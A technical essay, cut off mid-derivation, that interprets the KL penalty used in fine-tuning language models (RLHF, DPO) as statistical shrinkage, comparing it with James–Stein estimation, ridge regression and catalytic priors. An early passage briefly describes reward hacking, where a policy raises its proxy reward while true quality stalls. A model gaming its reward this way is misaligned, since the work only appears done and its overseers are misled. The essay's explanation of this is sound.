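# Penalties that keep a fine-tuned language model close to its starting model, read as statistical shrinkage

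## Fine-tuning with a penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means taking a network that has already learned from a vast amount of text and training it further on something narrower. Fine-tuning often includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a fixed earlier version of itself, called the reference policy. This looks similar to shrinkage, a method statisticians have long used to improve noisy estimates. They pull an estimate toward a value fixed in advance, accepting some bias in exchange for less variance.

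### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the network until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The resulting model is fluent and can reproduce many facts, but it continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a large pretrained Llama model prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about an executive order, plant breeders'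 rights and the calendar for 2009.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 such prompts for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

Good responses are expensive to write and much cheaper to compare, so the following stage uses comparisons. People see several responses to one prompt and rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts the rankings. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

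$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}},$$

so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. The data are noisy. Ouyang's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that even they, the researchers, agreed on the best of four responses only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. A reward model is therefore an estimate, and fresh comparisons from the same people would have produced a somewhat different one.

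In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is a proxy reward, meaning a stand-in for the quality that people want. Sometimes the proxy rises while true quality stays flat or falls, which researchers call reward hacking. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker that tests the final answer or runs the program can replace the reward model, which removes human disagreement from the score.

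### KL divergence and the penalised objective

For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the KL divergence on a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses and the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

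Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If training raises the probability of B to 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.223. If training eliminates B, so that the policy always gives A, the divergence is ln(1/0.8), which is exactly the same.

Swapping the two distributions gives the forward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is about 0.193 for the even split and infinite for the policy that never gives B. Fine-tuning penalties mostly use the reverse direction, with the trained policy first. It heavily penalizes giving responses that are improbable under the reference policy, and only lightly penalizes no longer giving responses that the reference policy gives. It is also convenient to estimate. Summing over every possible response is infeasible,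 but as Lambert explains, averaging $\log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses that the trained policy generates gives an estimate.

With a penalty, training seeks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, $y\sim\pi$ means that the responses come from the policy in training, $r$ is the proxy reward, and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. Suppose B earns a reward of 1 and A earns nothing. Staying at the reference policy is worth 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the even split is worth 0.5 − 0.223 = 0.277, while answering B every time is worth 1 − 1.609 = −0.609. With $\beta = 0.1$, answering B every time is worth more than the even split, 0.839 compared with 0.478.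 The best policy for any given $\beta$ has an exact formula, which reweights the reference policy by the exponentiated reward. In implementations, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty accrues token by token.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and to preserve some randomness in its output. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty was also part of the task, because the human judges looked at style and the researchers relied on the penalty for coherence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also cited the accuracy of the reward model and the diversity of responses. A penalty could help with error in the estimated reward without helping to keep a single model's output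 varied, or the reverse.

### Which model is the reference?

The penalty usually pulls the model toward the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, although people often describe it as a pull toward the pretrained distribution. InstructGPT used the supervised fine-tuned model as its reference policy, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as the usual choice. Lambert agrees, adding that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning is sometimes used instead.

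The difference matters because supervised fine-tuning has already changed the distribution. If that stage narrowed the model's responses or made it overconfident, a penalty for leaving the resulting model cannot correct the problem, and a strong penalty will preserve it. Ouyang and colleagues tied InstructGPT to pretraining through a separate term that rewarded the model for assigning high probability to pretraining text, because reinforcement learning had lowered its scores on public language benchmarks. Even Ziegler's reference policy, a version of GPT-2, was not quite the raw pretrained model. The researchers first fine-tuned it on a corpus of books for the style tasks, and in all their experiments they sharpened its probabilities to make likely tokens even more likely.

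Some algorithms, such as the baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), penalise distance from a recent snapshot of the policy. Because the snapshot is updated during training, the penalty limits the size of each step but does not keep the policy near any fixed model.

### Training on comparisons directly, and training without a reference

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same penalised objective but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact formula for the best policy and turned it round, so that the reward appears as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one response competes with another. Write $s(y)$ for the part that remains, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities for response $y$. For a comparison in which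 people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss to minimise is

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with each measured against the reference policy. No separate KL term appears, but $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ are the same quantities as before.

A reference-free method has no $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in its objective. Some preference methods, such as SimPO, leave it out. In reinforcement learning, $\beta$ can be set to zero, and the objective is then expected reward alone, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Olmo 3, an open family of models, is a current example. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies its reasoning version, which went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions, DPO on about 200,000 pairs,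 and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts with checkable answers and no KL penalty. Other variants skip the first two stages and apply reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

Even without a penalty, a policy may stay close to its starting model. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert shows a run with $\beta$ set to zero in which the developers still logged the divergence from the reference policy. The divergence rose and then fluctuated, while the reward kept climbing. Because distance from the starting model can be measured in any run, with or without a penalty, a finding that models which stay close do better does not by itself show that the penalty helps.

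### From melodies to agents

The penalised objective came from control theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* traces it to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016, published at a conference in 2017), Jaques, Gu and colleagues brought it to the fine-tuning of sequence models. They kept a frozen copy of a pretrained network and penalised departures from it. Lambert classes the paper as work on dialogue agents, but its experiments generated melodies and drug-like molecules.

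Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. Their reason for using it was close to a statistician's. They had a fixed batch of conversations, so their estimates of how well people would receive a reply were noisy where the batch held little relevant data. An algorithm that picks the highest of many noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high by chance, and theirs could not correct the estimate by trying out the reply. Penalising distance from a pretrained model kept the algorithm near replies for which data existed.

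Two months later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. In some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen divergence from the starting model. InstructGPT used the same method with GPT-3, and DPO included the reference policy in its loss.

Most training on human preferences still uses the penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert, but developers have begun to drop it in training for reasoning. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two projects from 2025, by Hu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, that trained successfully without it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training that kept a penalty but varied its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in mathematics. Moonshot's Kimi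 models, from K2 to K3, use no reference policy, according to Lambert. In their own recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on $\beta = 0$.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes removing the penalty from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Later stages of training then eroded skills learned in earlier ones, so the developers added a final stage that trained the model on the log-ratio between earlier checkpoints and the current policy. Maximising that log-ratio on the policy's own samples is the same as minimising reverse KL to those checkpoints, so the final stage again penalised distance from a reference, with earlier checkpoints in place of the starting model.

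### Two kinds of variation

The word "variance" can lead readers to confuse estimator variance with output diversity. Estimator variance is how much the trained model would change if the developers drew their training data again. Output diversity is how much one trained model's responses to the same prompt vary.

Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a fruit, the only possible responses are "apple" and "pear", and people prefer each half of the time. A developer collects eleven comparisons and trains the policy to always give the answer that won the majority, which is decided by chance. If the developer redrew the eleven comparisons many times, about half of the resulting policies would always answer "apple" and the rest would always answer "pear". Each policy has no output diversity, yet the estimator variance is at its maximum of 0.25, because the probability of "apple" is equally likely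 to be 0 or 1 depending on the draw.

If the developer instead ignores the comparisons and keeps a reference policy that gives each fruit half of the time, every redraw yields the same policy, so the estimator variance is zero and output diversity is at its maximum. If the reference policy always answers "apple", the estimator variance and output diversity are both zero. A strong enough pull toward any fixed reference therefore removes estimator variance, but its effect on output diversity depends on how varied the reference policy's answers are.

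Training adds randomness even when the data stay the same. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference policy. They omitted error bars from one set of human evaluations because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs, which they believed was the largest source of variance.

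In statistics, shrinkage means accepting some bias in an estimator to reduce its variance. Is the KL penalty shrinkage in this sense, with the reference policy as its target? What do developers lose when they remove it?

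## Shrinkage in statistics: accepting bias to reduce variance

Statisticians often judge an estimator $\hat\mu$ of an unknown quantity $\mu$ by its mean squared error, the average of $(\hat\mu-\mu)^2$ over all the datasets that chance could have produced. Let $m$ be the average of $\hat\mu$ over those datasets. The error $\hat\mu-\mu$ is the sum of $\hat\mu-m$ and $m-\mu$. Squaring the sum and averaging gives

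$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\mu-\mu)^2\big] = (m-\mu)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\mu-m)^2\big],$$

because $\hat\mu-m$ averages to zero and the cross term vanishes. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

An estimator with some bias can therefore have a smaller error than one with none. A single measurement $z$ of $\mu$, with noise of variance 1, is an unbiased estimate with a mean squared error of 1. A shrinkage estimator instead reports $t + c(z-t)$, where the target $t$ is chosen before seeing the data and the factor $c$ is between 0 and 1. Its mean squared error is $(1-c)^2(\mu-t)^2 + c^2$. With $c=0.5$ and $\mu$ one unit from the target, that is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half the error of the raw measurement. If $\mu$ is three units away, it is 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, which is 2.5 times the error of the raw measurement. The best $c$ depends on the distance between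 $t$ and $\mu$, which is unknown, so we can't be sure that shrinking a single measurement toward a given target will reduce the error.

### The James–Stein estimator

In the 1950s Charles Stein proved that with three or more quantities there is a way to shrink that never loses on average, wherever the target is. He and his student Willard James published a simple formula for it in 1961. Take $N$ independent measurements $z_1,\dots,z_N$ of $N$ unknown means $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N$, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and a fixed target $t$ with one value for each mean. Let $S=\sum_i (z_i-t_i)^2$ be the squared distance from the measurements to the target. The James–Stein estimator is

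$$\hat\mu_i = t_i + \Big(1-\frac{N-2}{S}\Big)(z_i-t_i).$$

If $N\ge 3$, the estimates $\hat\mu_i$ have a lower expected total squared error, $\mathbb{E}\sum_i(\hat\mu_i-\mu_i)^2$, than the raw measurements for every possible set of true means. The target can be any point fixed in advance. If the target is instead the average of the measurements, the formula uses $N-3$ in place of $N-2$, and the result requires at least four means.

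With ten means and a squared distance of 20, the factor is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6, so a measurement two units above its target becomes an estimate 1.2 units above it. At a squared distance of 80 the factor would be 0.9. The formula uses the data to judge the target. Noise alone contributes 10 to $S$ on average, so a value of 20 suggests that the true means lie at a squared distance of about 10 from the target, while a value of 80 suggests that the target is poor and the pull should be weak. (Below 8 the factor turns negative, and statisticians usually replace it with zero.)

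Bradley Efron gives a short proof in a textbook chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*. For any estimator of this kind,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\mu-\mu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|z-\hat\mu\|^2 - N + 2\sum_i \mathrm{cov}(\hat\mu_i,z_i).$$

The covariances measure how closely the estimates follow the noise. For the raw measurements the first term is zero and each covariance is 1, so the total is $-N+2N=N$. The James–Stein estimator moves away from the measurements, which adds $(N-2)^2/S$ through the first term. It also follows the noise less, and the sum of the covariances falls by the same amount on average. Since the covariances count twice, the net result is

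$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\mu-\mu\|^2 = N - \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{(N-2)^2}{S}\Big],$$

which is always below $N$. The step that evaluates the covariances integrates the normal density by parts, and this is where the proof needs Gaussian noise.

If the true means sit exactly at the target, $S$ consists only of noise and the average of $1/S$ is $1/(N-2)$. With ten means, the total error is then 10 − 64/8 = 2, compared with 10 for the raw measurements. Someone who knew that the target was right would report it and make no error. The remaining error of 2 arises because the amount of shrinkage has to be estimated from the data. As the true means move away from the target, $S$ grows and the reduction in error falls toward zero but never becomes negative.

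A shrinkage factor fixed in advance has no such guarantee. With ten means at squared distance $D$ from the target, a constant factor of 0.6 gives a total error of $0.16D+3.6$, which is greater than the unshrunk error of 10 when $D$ is above 40.

| Squared distance of the true means from the target | Raw measurements | Constant factor of 0.6 | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
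| 10 | 10 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 40 | 10 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 19.6 | 9.4 |

The constant factor does slightly better than James–Stein at a distance of 10, where 0.6 happens to be close to the best choice, but far worse at 100. A KL penalty whose strength the developer sets before training is more like the constant factor. The penalty can reduce error when the reference policy is good, but Stein's theorem does not guarantee that it will.

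The theorem is narrow in other ways too. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, recalls that attempts to extend it to other kinds of noise, or to losses other than total squared error, produced encouraging results for large samples but not the same guarantee for finite ones. In his account, the lasting contribution was the general case for deliberate bias "for the sake of better group performances".

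### Why a single estimate can get worse

The guarantee applies to the total squared error, and the error on an individual mean can still increase. In a thousand simulations, Efron estimated ten means by shrinking their measurements toward zero. Nine of the means lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine means near zero, but it nearly doubled the error on the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. The formula multiplies every measurement by the same factor, so the bias it introduces is proportional to a mean's distance from the target. The nine means near zero made the factor smaller, which pulled the estimate of the tenth too far toward zero.

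His other example comes from baseball. Early in the 1970 season, 18 players had each batted 45 times, and Efron used their averages to predict how they would hit for the rest of the year. Shrinking toward the group average of .265 cut the total squared error to 28% of what the raw averages gave. Roberto Clemente had started at .400. Shrinkage lowered his estimate to .294, and he went on to hit .346. The shrunken estimate was about as far below the truth as the raw average was above it, so his prediction hardly improved. Efron's remedy is to cap how far any estimate may move. A cap of one standard deviation of the noise puts Clemente at .334 and gives up only about 10% of the overall advantage.

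The same thing could happen to a language model that developers judge by an average score. Pulling the model toward the reference policy might raise the average while making the model worse at a task where the reference was far from right.

### Empirical Bayes

The James–Stein formula also has a Bayesian derivation. Someone who believes, before seeing any data, that the means are normally distributed around zero with variance $A$ should estimate each one by $\frac{A}{A+1}z_i$, or $\big(1-\frac{1}{A+1}\big)z_i$. With ten means, if the prior is correct and $A=1$, this halves the average total error from 10 to 5. $A$ is usually unknown, but the measurements have variance $A+1$, and $(N-2)/S$ is an unbiased estimate of $1/(A+1)$. Substituting it gives the James–Stein estimator, whose average total error in the same example is 6, which is 1 more than if $A$ were known. Statisticians call this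 approach empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the same data the prior is then used to interpret.

With enough data, statisticians can estimate the shape of the prior as well as its width. Efron compared James–Stein shrinkage with a method that allows the prior a wide range of shapes, using a study of the activity of 6,033 genes in prostate cancer patients and healthy men. The James–Stein factor was 0.224, so a gene with a measured difference of 4 got an estimate of about 0.9. The more flexible method gave the same gene an estimate of 2.56. Most of the genes probably do not differ between the groups (a related calculation put the share at 82.5%) and a few differ a lot, so using a single factor for all of them shrinks the estimates for those few far too much.

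### Ridge regression with a nonzero target

Regression extends the idea to quantities that the data inform unequally. Let $y = X\theta + \text{noise}$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $\theta$ is a vector of unknown coefficients, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that best fit $y$. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, which pulls them toward zero. Nothing requires the target to be zero, and with some other vector $\theta_0$ in its place the problem is to minimise

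$$\|y-X\theta\|^2+\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

with solution

$$\hat\theta = (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}(X^\top y+\lambda\theta_0).$$

Along an eigenvector of $X^\top X$ with eigenvalue $d$, the ridge estimate is a weighted average of the least-squares estimate, with weight $d/(d+\lambda)$, and the target, with weight $\lambda/(d+\lambda)$. A larger eigenvalue means the data contain more information about that direction. With $\lambda=1$ and $d=100$, least squares gets 99% of the weight and the variance barely changes. With $d=0.1$, least squares has a variance of $10\sigma^2$. Ridge puts 91% of the weight on the target, which reduces the variance to about $0.08\sigma^2$ but introduces a bias equal to 91% of the target's error in that direction. Ridge therefore shrinks strongly only in directions where the data are uninformative, whereas James–Stein shrinks every direction by the same factor.

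In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior belief that $\theta$ is normally distributed around $\theta_0$ with variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$ in every direction. The ridge solution is both the mean and the peak of the posterior, the updated belief after seeing the data. A large $\lambda$ means confidence that the true $\theta$ is near $\theta_0$. If an earlier model has learned something relevant, its coefficients are a more natural centre for the prior than zero.

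### Pulling a network toward its pretrained weights

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) applied this penalty to image-classification networks in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. Fine-tuning at the time commonly included weight decay, which adds $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss and pulls the weights $w$ toward zero. They thought it was inconsistent to start training at the pretrained weights $w^0$, presumably because those were valuable, and then use a penalty that pulls the network away from them. Their alternative, $L^2$-SP (for "starting point"), replaced the penalty with $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w-w^0\|^2$. The final classification layer was new for each task, so it had no pretrained values and kept ordinary weight decay.

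They took networks pretrained on ImageNet (photographs of objects) or Places 365 (photographs of scenes) and fine-tuned them on smaller collections of indoor scenes, dog breeds and everyday objects. They chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation and ran the best configuration five times. In the table, accuracy is in percent, and the last two columns show how many percentage points the network lost on its pretraining task.

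| New task | Training images per class | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, $L^2$-SP | Loss on old task, weight decay | Loss on old task, $L^2$-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | 80 | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 100 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech 256, small | 30 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, large | 60 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |

Both methods started from the same pretrained weights, so the gain comes from the centre of the penalty, not the starting point. On Caltech 256, the gain was also larger with 30 images per class than with 60, as expected from shrinkage, since a good target helps most when data are scarce. However, the experiment did not measure estimator variance, because the five runs used the same training images and differed only in the randomness of the optimiser and the initial values of the last layer.

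Li and colleagues noted the connection with Stein. They also showed that if the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, $L^2$-SP averages the old weights and the weights that training without a penalty would reach, in the same proportions as ridge regression. They cautioned that shrinkage works best when the target is close to the true parameters, and that "the notion of 'true parameters' is not readily applicable to deep networks". One reason is that very different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weight vector but not the function. The bias of a weight therefore has no clear meaning, although the bias of a prediction still does. A KL penalty avoids this difficulty because it compares the two models' outputs rather than their weights.

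They also tried a penalty closer to KL, which weighted each parameter's squared distance from its starting value by its Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the pretrained network's output probabilities are to that parameter. For small changes, half this weighted distance approximates the KL divergence between the old outputs and the new ones, if one ignores interactions between parameters. Networks trained with this penalty retained slightly more of the old skill than those trained with plain $L^2$-SP, but did no better on the new tasks.

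### When the target is itself an estimate

So far the target has been a fixed point, but a pretrained model is an estimate from data and has errors of its own. Consider one unknown quantity again. A measurement from the new task has variance 1. An estimate from an earlier, related task has variance 0.1, and its average is off by 0.5 because the tasks differ. Putting weight $w$ on the new measurement and $1-w$ on the old estimate gives a mean squared error of

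$$w^2 + (1-w)^2(0.25+0.1).$$

The best weight on the new measurement is about 0.26, which gives an error of about 0.26. The error is 1 using the new measurement alone and 0.35 using the old estimate alone.

Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, published in October 2026, worked this out for regression with many coefficients. A first ridge regression, with target zero, learns from a source dataset. A second learns from the new task's data, with the first one's solution as its target. Their first theorem approximates the expected prediction error on the new task, with explicit bounds on the approximation, as a sum of four terms:

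- a variance from the noise in the new data;
- a variance from the noise in the source data, which the second regression inherits through its target;
- a squared bias from the gap between the new task's true coefficients and what the source regression would learn on average, which includes both the difference between the tasks and the first regression's own pull toward zero;
- a further bias term that arises because the first regression shrinks by different amounts depending on which source inputs it happened to see.

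A stronger pull in the second regression lowers the first of these and raises the other three. The inherited variance is easy to overlook when nobody intends to retrain the reference model. If the pretraining data are also treated as random, some estimator variance remains no matter how strong the pull is.

In the example with one quantity, the best mixture beats both of its ingredients, and that is true whenever their errors are independent and neither is perfect. Shabanzadeh and colleagues asked for something harder, which is that the error should fall at a faster rate as the datasets grow. Here they assumed that the two tasks share the same true coefficients and differ in their inputs. The variance of the inputs along the $k$-th direction falls off as $k^{-a}$ in the source data and $k^{-b}$ in the new data. The new task has $n$ examples and the source has about $n^\gamma$. Transfer then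 has a better rate than either dataset alone when two conditions hold:

$$b-a>1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{b-a}{1+2s}<\gamma<1,$$

where $s$ describes how quickly the higher directions stop mattering for the new task's predictions. Under these conditions the error falls as $n^{-(b-a-1+\gamma)/(b-a)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that exponent in the worst case even with both datasets in hand at once.

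For the values in the simulations, $a=2$, $b=6$ and $s=3.6$, the lower limit on $\gamma$ is about 0.51. With $\gamma=0.75$, multiplying $n$ by ten divides the error by about 8.7 under transfer, 7.6 with the new data alone and 5.6 with the source data alone. The improvement is modest and requires a source dataset smaller than the new one. When the source is at least as large ($\gamma\ge 1$), the source data alone achieve the best possible rate, and the new data can only improve the constant. Language models have far more pretraining data than fine-tuning data, which would put them in the second case, but fine-tuning is meant to change what the model does, so the assumption of identical coefficients would be the first to fail.

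Shabanzadeh and colleagues then removed the penalty from the second step. They started from the source solution and made one pass through the new data with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients after each example. The step sizes shrank on a set schedule. Under the same conditions, this method reached the same rate as the penalised regression, so in this model a good starting point and a limited amount of training can replace the penalty.

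They also ran experiments on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They pretrained it on educational web text and fine-tuned it on between 2 million and 67 million tokens of Python code. They either fixed the web text at about 15 million tokens or increased it along with the code. One of the fine-tuning methods pulled the weights toward their pretrained values after every optimiser step, in the manner of $L^2$-SP. With a fixed amount of web text, fine-tuning did better than training on code alone when code was scarce, and the gap gradually closed as code became plentiful. When the web text grew too, the loss from fine-tuning could fall faster over the smaller budgets than the loss from training on either dataset alone, as in the theory. This advantage was clear after one pass through the code but weakened over several passes. The experiments mainly compare having a pretrained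 model with not having one, so they support the general account of transfer better than they support the penalty.

### Catalytic priors

The penalties above measure squared distance between parameters. Catalytic priors measure KL divergence between predictions, as fine-tuning penalties do. *Catalytic Priors* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method for cases in which a complex model has too many parameters for the available data. The statistician first fits a simpler model $g$, which the data can support, and uses it to generate a large number $M$ of synthetic data points. The complex model then trains on the real and synthetic data together. Each synthetic point counts for $\tau/M$ of a real one, so together they count for $\tau$ real observations.

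As $M$ grows, the synthetic part of the objective approaches $\tau$ times the average log-probability that the complex model $f$ gives to data from $g$. That average equals $-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f)$ plus a quantity that depends only on $g$. The best fit, as Li and Huang (2024), in *Bayesian Inference on Cox Regression Models Using Catalytic Prior Distributions*, write it, therefore minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \log f(y_i\mid x_i,\theta) \;+\; \tau\,\mathbb{E}_{x^*}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(g(\cdot\mid x^*)\,\big\|\,f(\cdot\mid x^*,\theta)\big)\Big],$$

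where $x^*$ stands for the synthetic inputs. The first term rewards fitting the data and the second penalises leaving the simpler model.

A coin shows that this is shrinkage in the exact sense. Let the simpler model be a fair coin, let $\tau=4$, and let the data be nine heads in ten tosses. Minimising the objective gives a probability of heads of (9 + 2)/(10 + 4), or about 0.79. This is a weighted average of the observed frequency, 0.9, with weight 10/14, and the fair coin's 0.5, with weight 4/14. The same holds for any finite list of outcomes. If outcome $y$ occurred $n_y$ times in $n$ observations, the estimate is

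$$\hat p(y)=\frac{n_y+\tau\,g(y)}{n+\tau}.$$

If the true probability of heads is 0.7, the raw frequency from ten tosses has a mean squared error of 0.021. The shrunken estimate has a squared bias of 0.0033 and a variance of 0.0107, which add up to a mean squared error of 0.014, a third less. If the true probability is 0.95, shrinking toward 0.5 raises the error from 0.005 to 0.019, because 0.5 is far from the true value.

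Huang and colleagues show that the correspondence is also exact in linear regression with Gaussian noise when the simpler model is a restricted version of the full one. The KL term becomes a squared distance from the simpler model's coefficients, weighted by how the synthetic inputs vary, so a catalytic prior is ridge regression with a nonzero target. If the inputs are uncorrelated and standardised and the simpler model ignores them, this becomes ordinary ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients toward zero.

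They tested the method on data from a job-assistance programme in San Diego in the 1980s, using a model with 24 coefficients to estimate the programme's effect on employment. The estimate from all 3,211 people served as the benchmark. For each of several sample sizes, they drew 250 random subsamples and measured how far each method's estimate fell from the benchmark. With 100 people, the mean squared error was 0.141 for the catalytic prior, 0.722 for a standard alternative that shrinks toward zero, and above 50 without shrinkage. With 400 people, the errors were 0.021, 0.025 and 0.027 in the same order, and with 1,600 people they were all 0.003. Unlike the $L^2$-SP experiment, this one varied the data. The benefit of shrinkage disappeared as the sample grew.

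Li and Huang, who extended the method to survival analysis, call it empirical Bayes because the simpler model is fitted to the same data as the complex model. They describe $\tau$ as increasing bias to reduce variance. A common default is to set $\tau$ equal to the number of parameters, but it can also be chosen by cross-validation.

A catalytic prior differs from a KL penalty in fine-tuning in three ways. It uses the forward KL divergence, while fine-tuning uses the reverse. Its reference is a simpler model trained on the same data, rather than a richer model trained on other data. And its penalty is weighed against the log-probability of observed outcomes, whereas the penalty in reinforcement learning is weighed against a reward. The last difference matters most for the comparison because the weighted-average formula depends on it.

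### Priors on the divergence itself

Some statisticians go further and treat the distance from a reference model as the unknown quantity. In *Predictive Complexity Priors*, Nalisnick, Gordon and Hernández-Lobato (2020) place a prior on the KL divergence between a model's predictions and those of a simpler reference, such as the same neural network with one layer fewer. They then convert it into a prior on the setting that controls how freely the model's weights can vary. They put the full model first and the reference second, as in the usual fine-tuning penalty, because this order measures the information lost by using the reference in place of the full model. The other order would measure how well the flexible model can imitate the simple one, which it should be able to do easily.

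The shape of the prior determines what happens when the data conflict with the reference. Nalisnick and colleagues compared several shapes, including a heavy-tailed one that gives large divergences a small but not negligible probability. Under that prior, strong evidence that the reference is too simple can outweigh the preference for it. A penalty of fixed strength does not ease at large divergences, because it grows by the same amount with each additional unit of divergence.

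Abba, Williams and Reich (2024), in *A Bayesian shrinkage estimator for transfer learning*, use a related prior to estimate a set of normal means, the problem Stein started with, but shrink towards an estimate from an earlier task. An unknown parameter controls how far the new means may differ from the old ones. At zero, the method pools the two datasets as if they came from the same source, and at infinity it uses only the new data. Their prior favours small values, measured by the square root of the KL divergence from full pooling, and the data help determine how strongly to shrink.

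That version shrinks every mean to the same degree. When most means are the same in both tasks and a few are very different, Abba and colleagues use the horseshoe prior, which gives each mean its own degree of shrinkage. It shrinks small differences from the old estimate almost to zero. For large differences, the shrinkage fades and the bias disappears, so an outlying mean like the tenth in Efron's simulation keeps most of its measured value while the others still benefit from the target.

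## What the KL penalty does to a policy

The penalised objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate how an estimated reward and any error in it affect the trained policy's probabilities.

### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The task is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that add up to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

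*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's responses, gives a short derivation. It attaches a multiplier $\lambda$ to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1 and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ times a factor that is the same for every response. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the solution is

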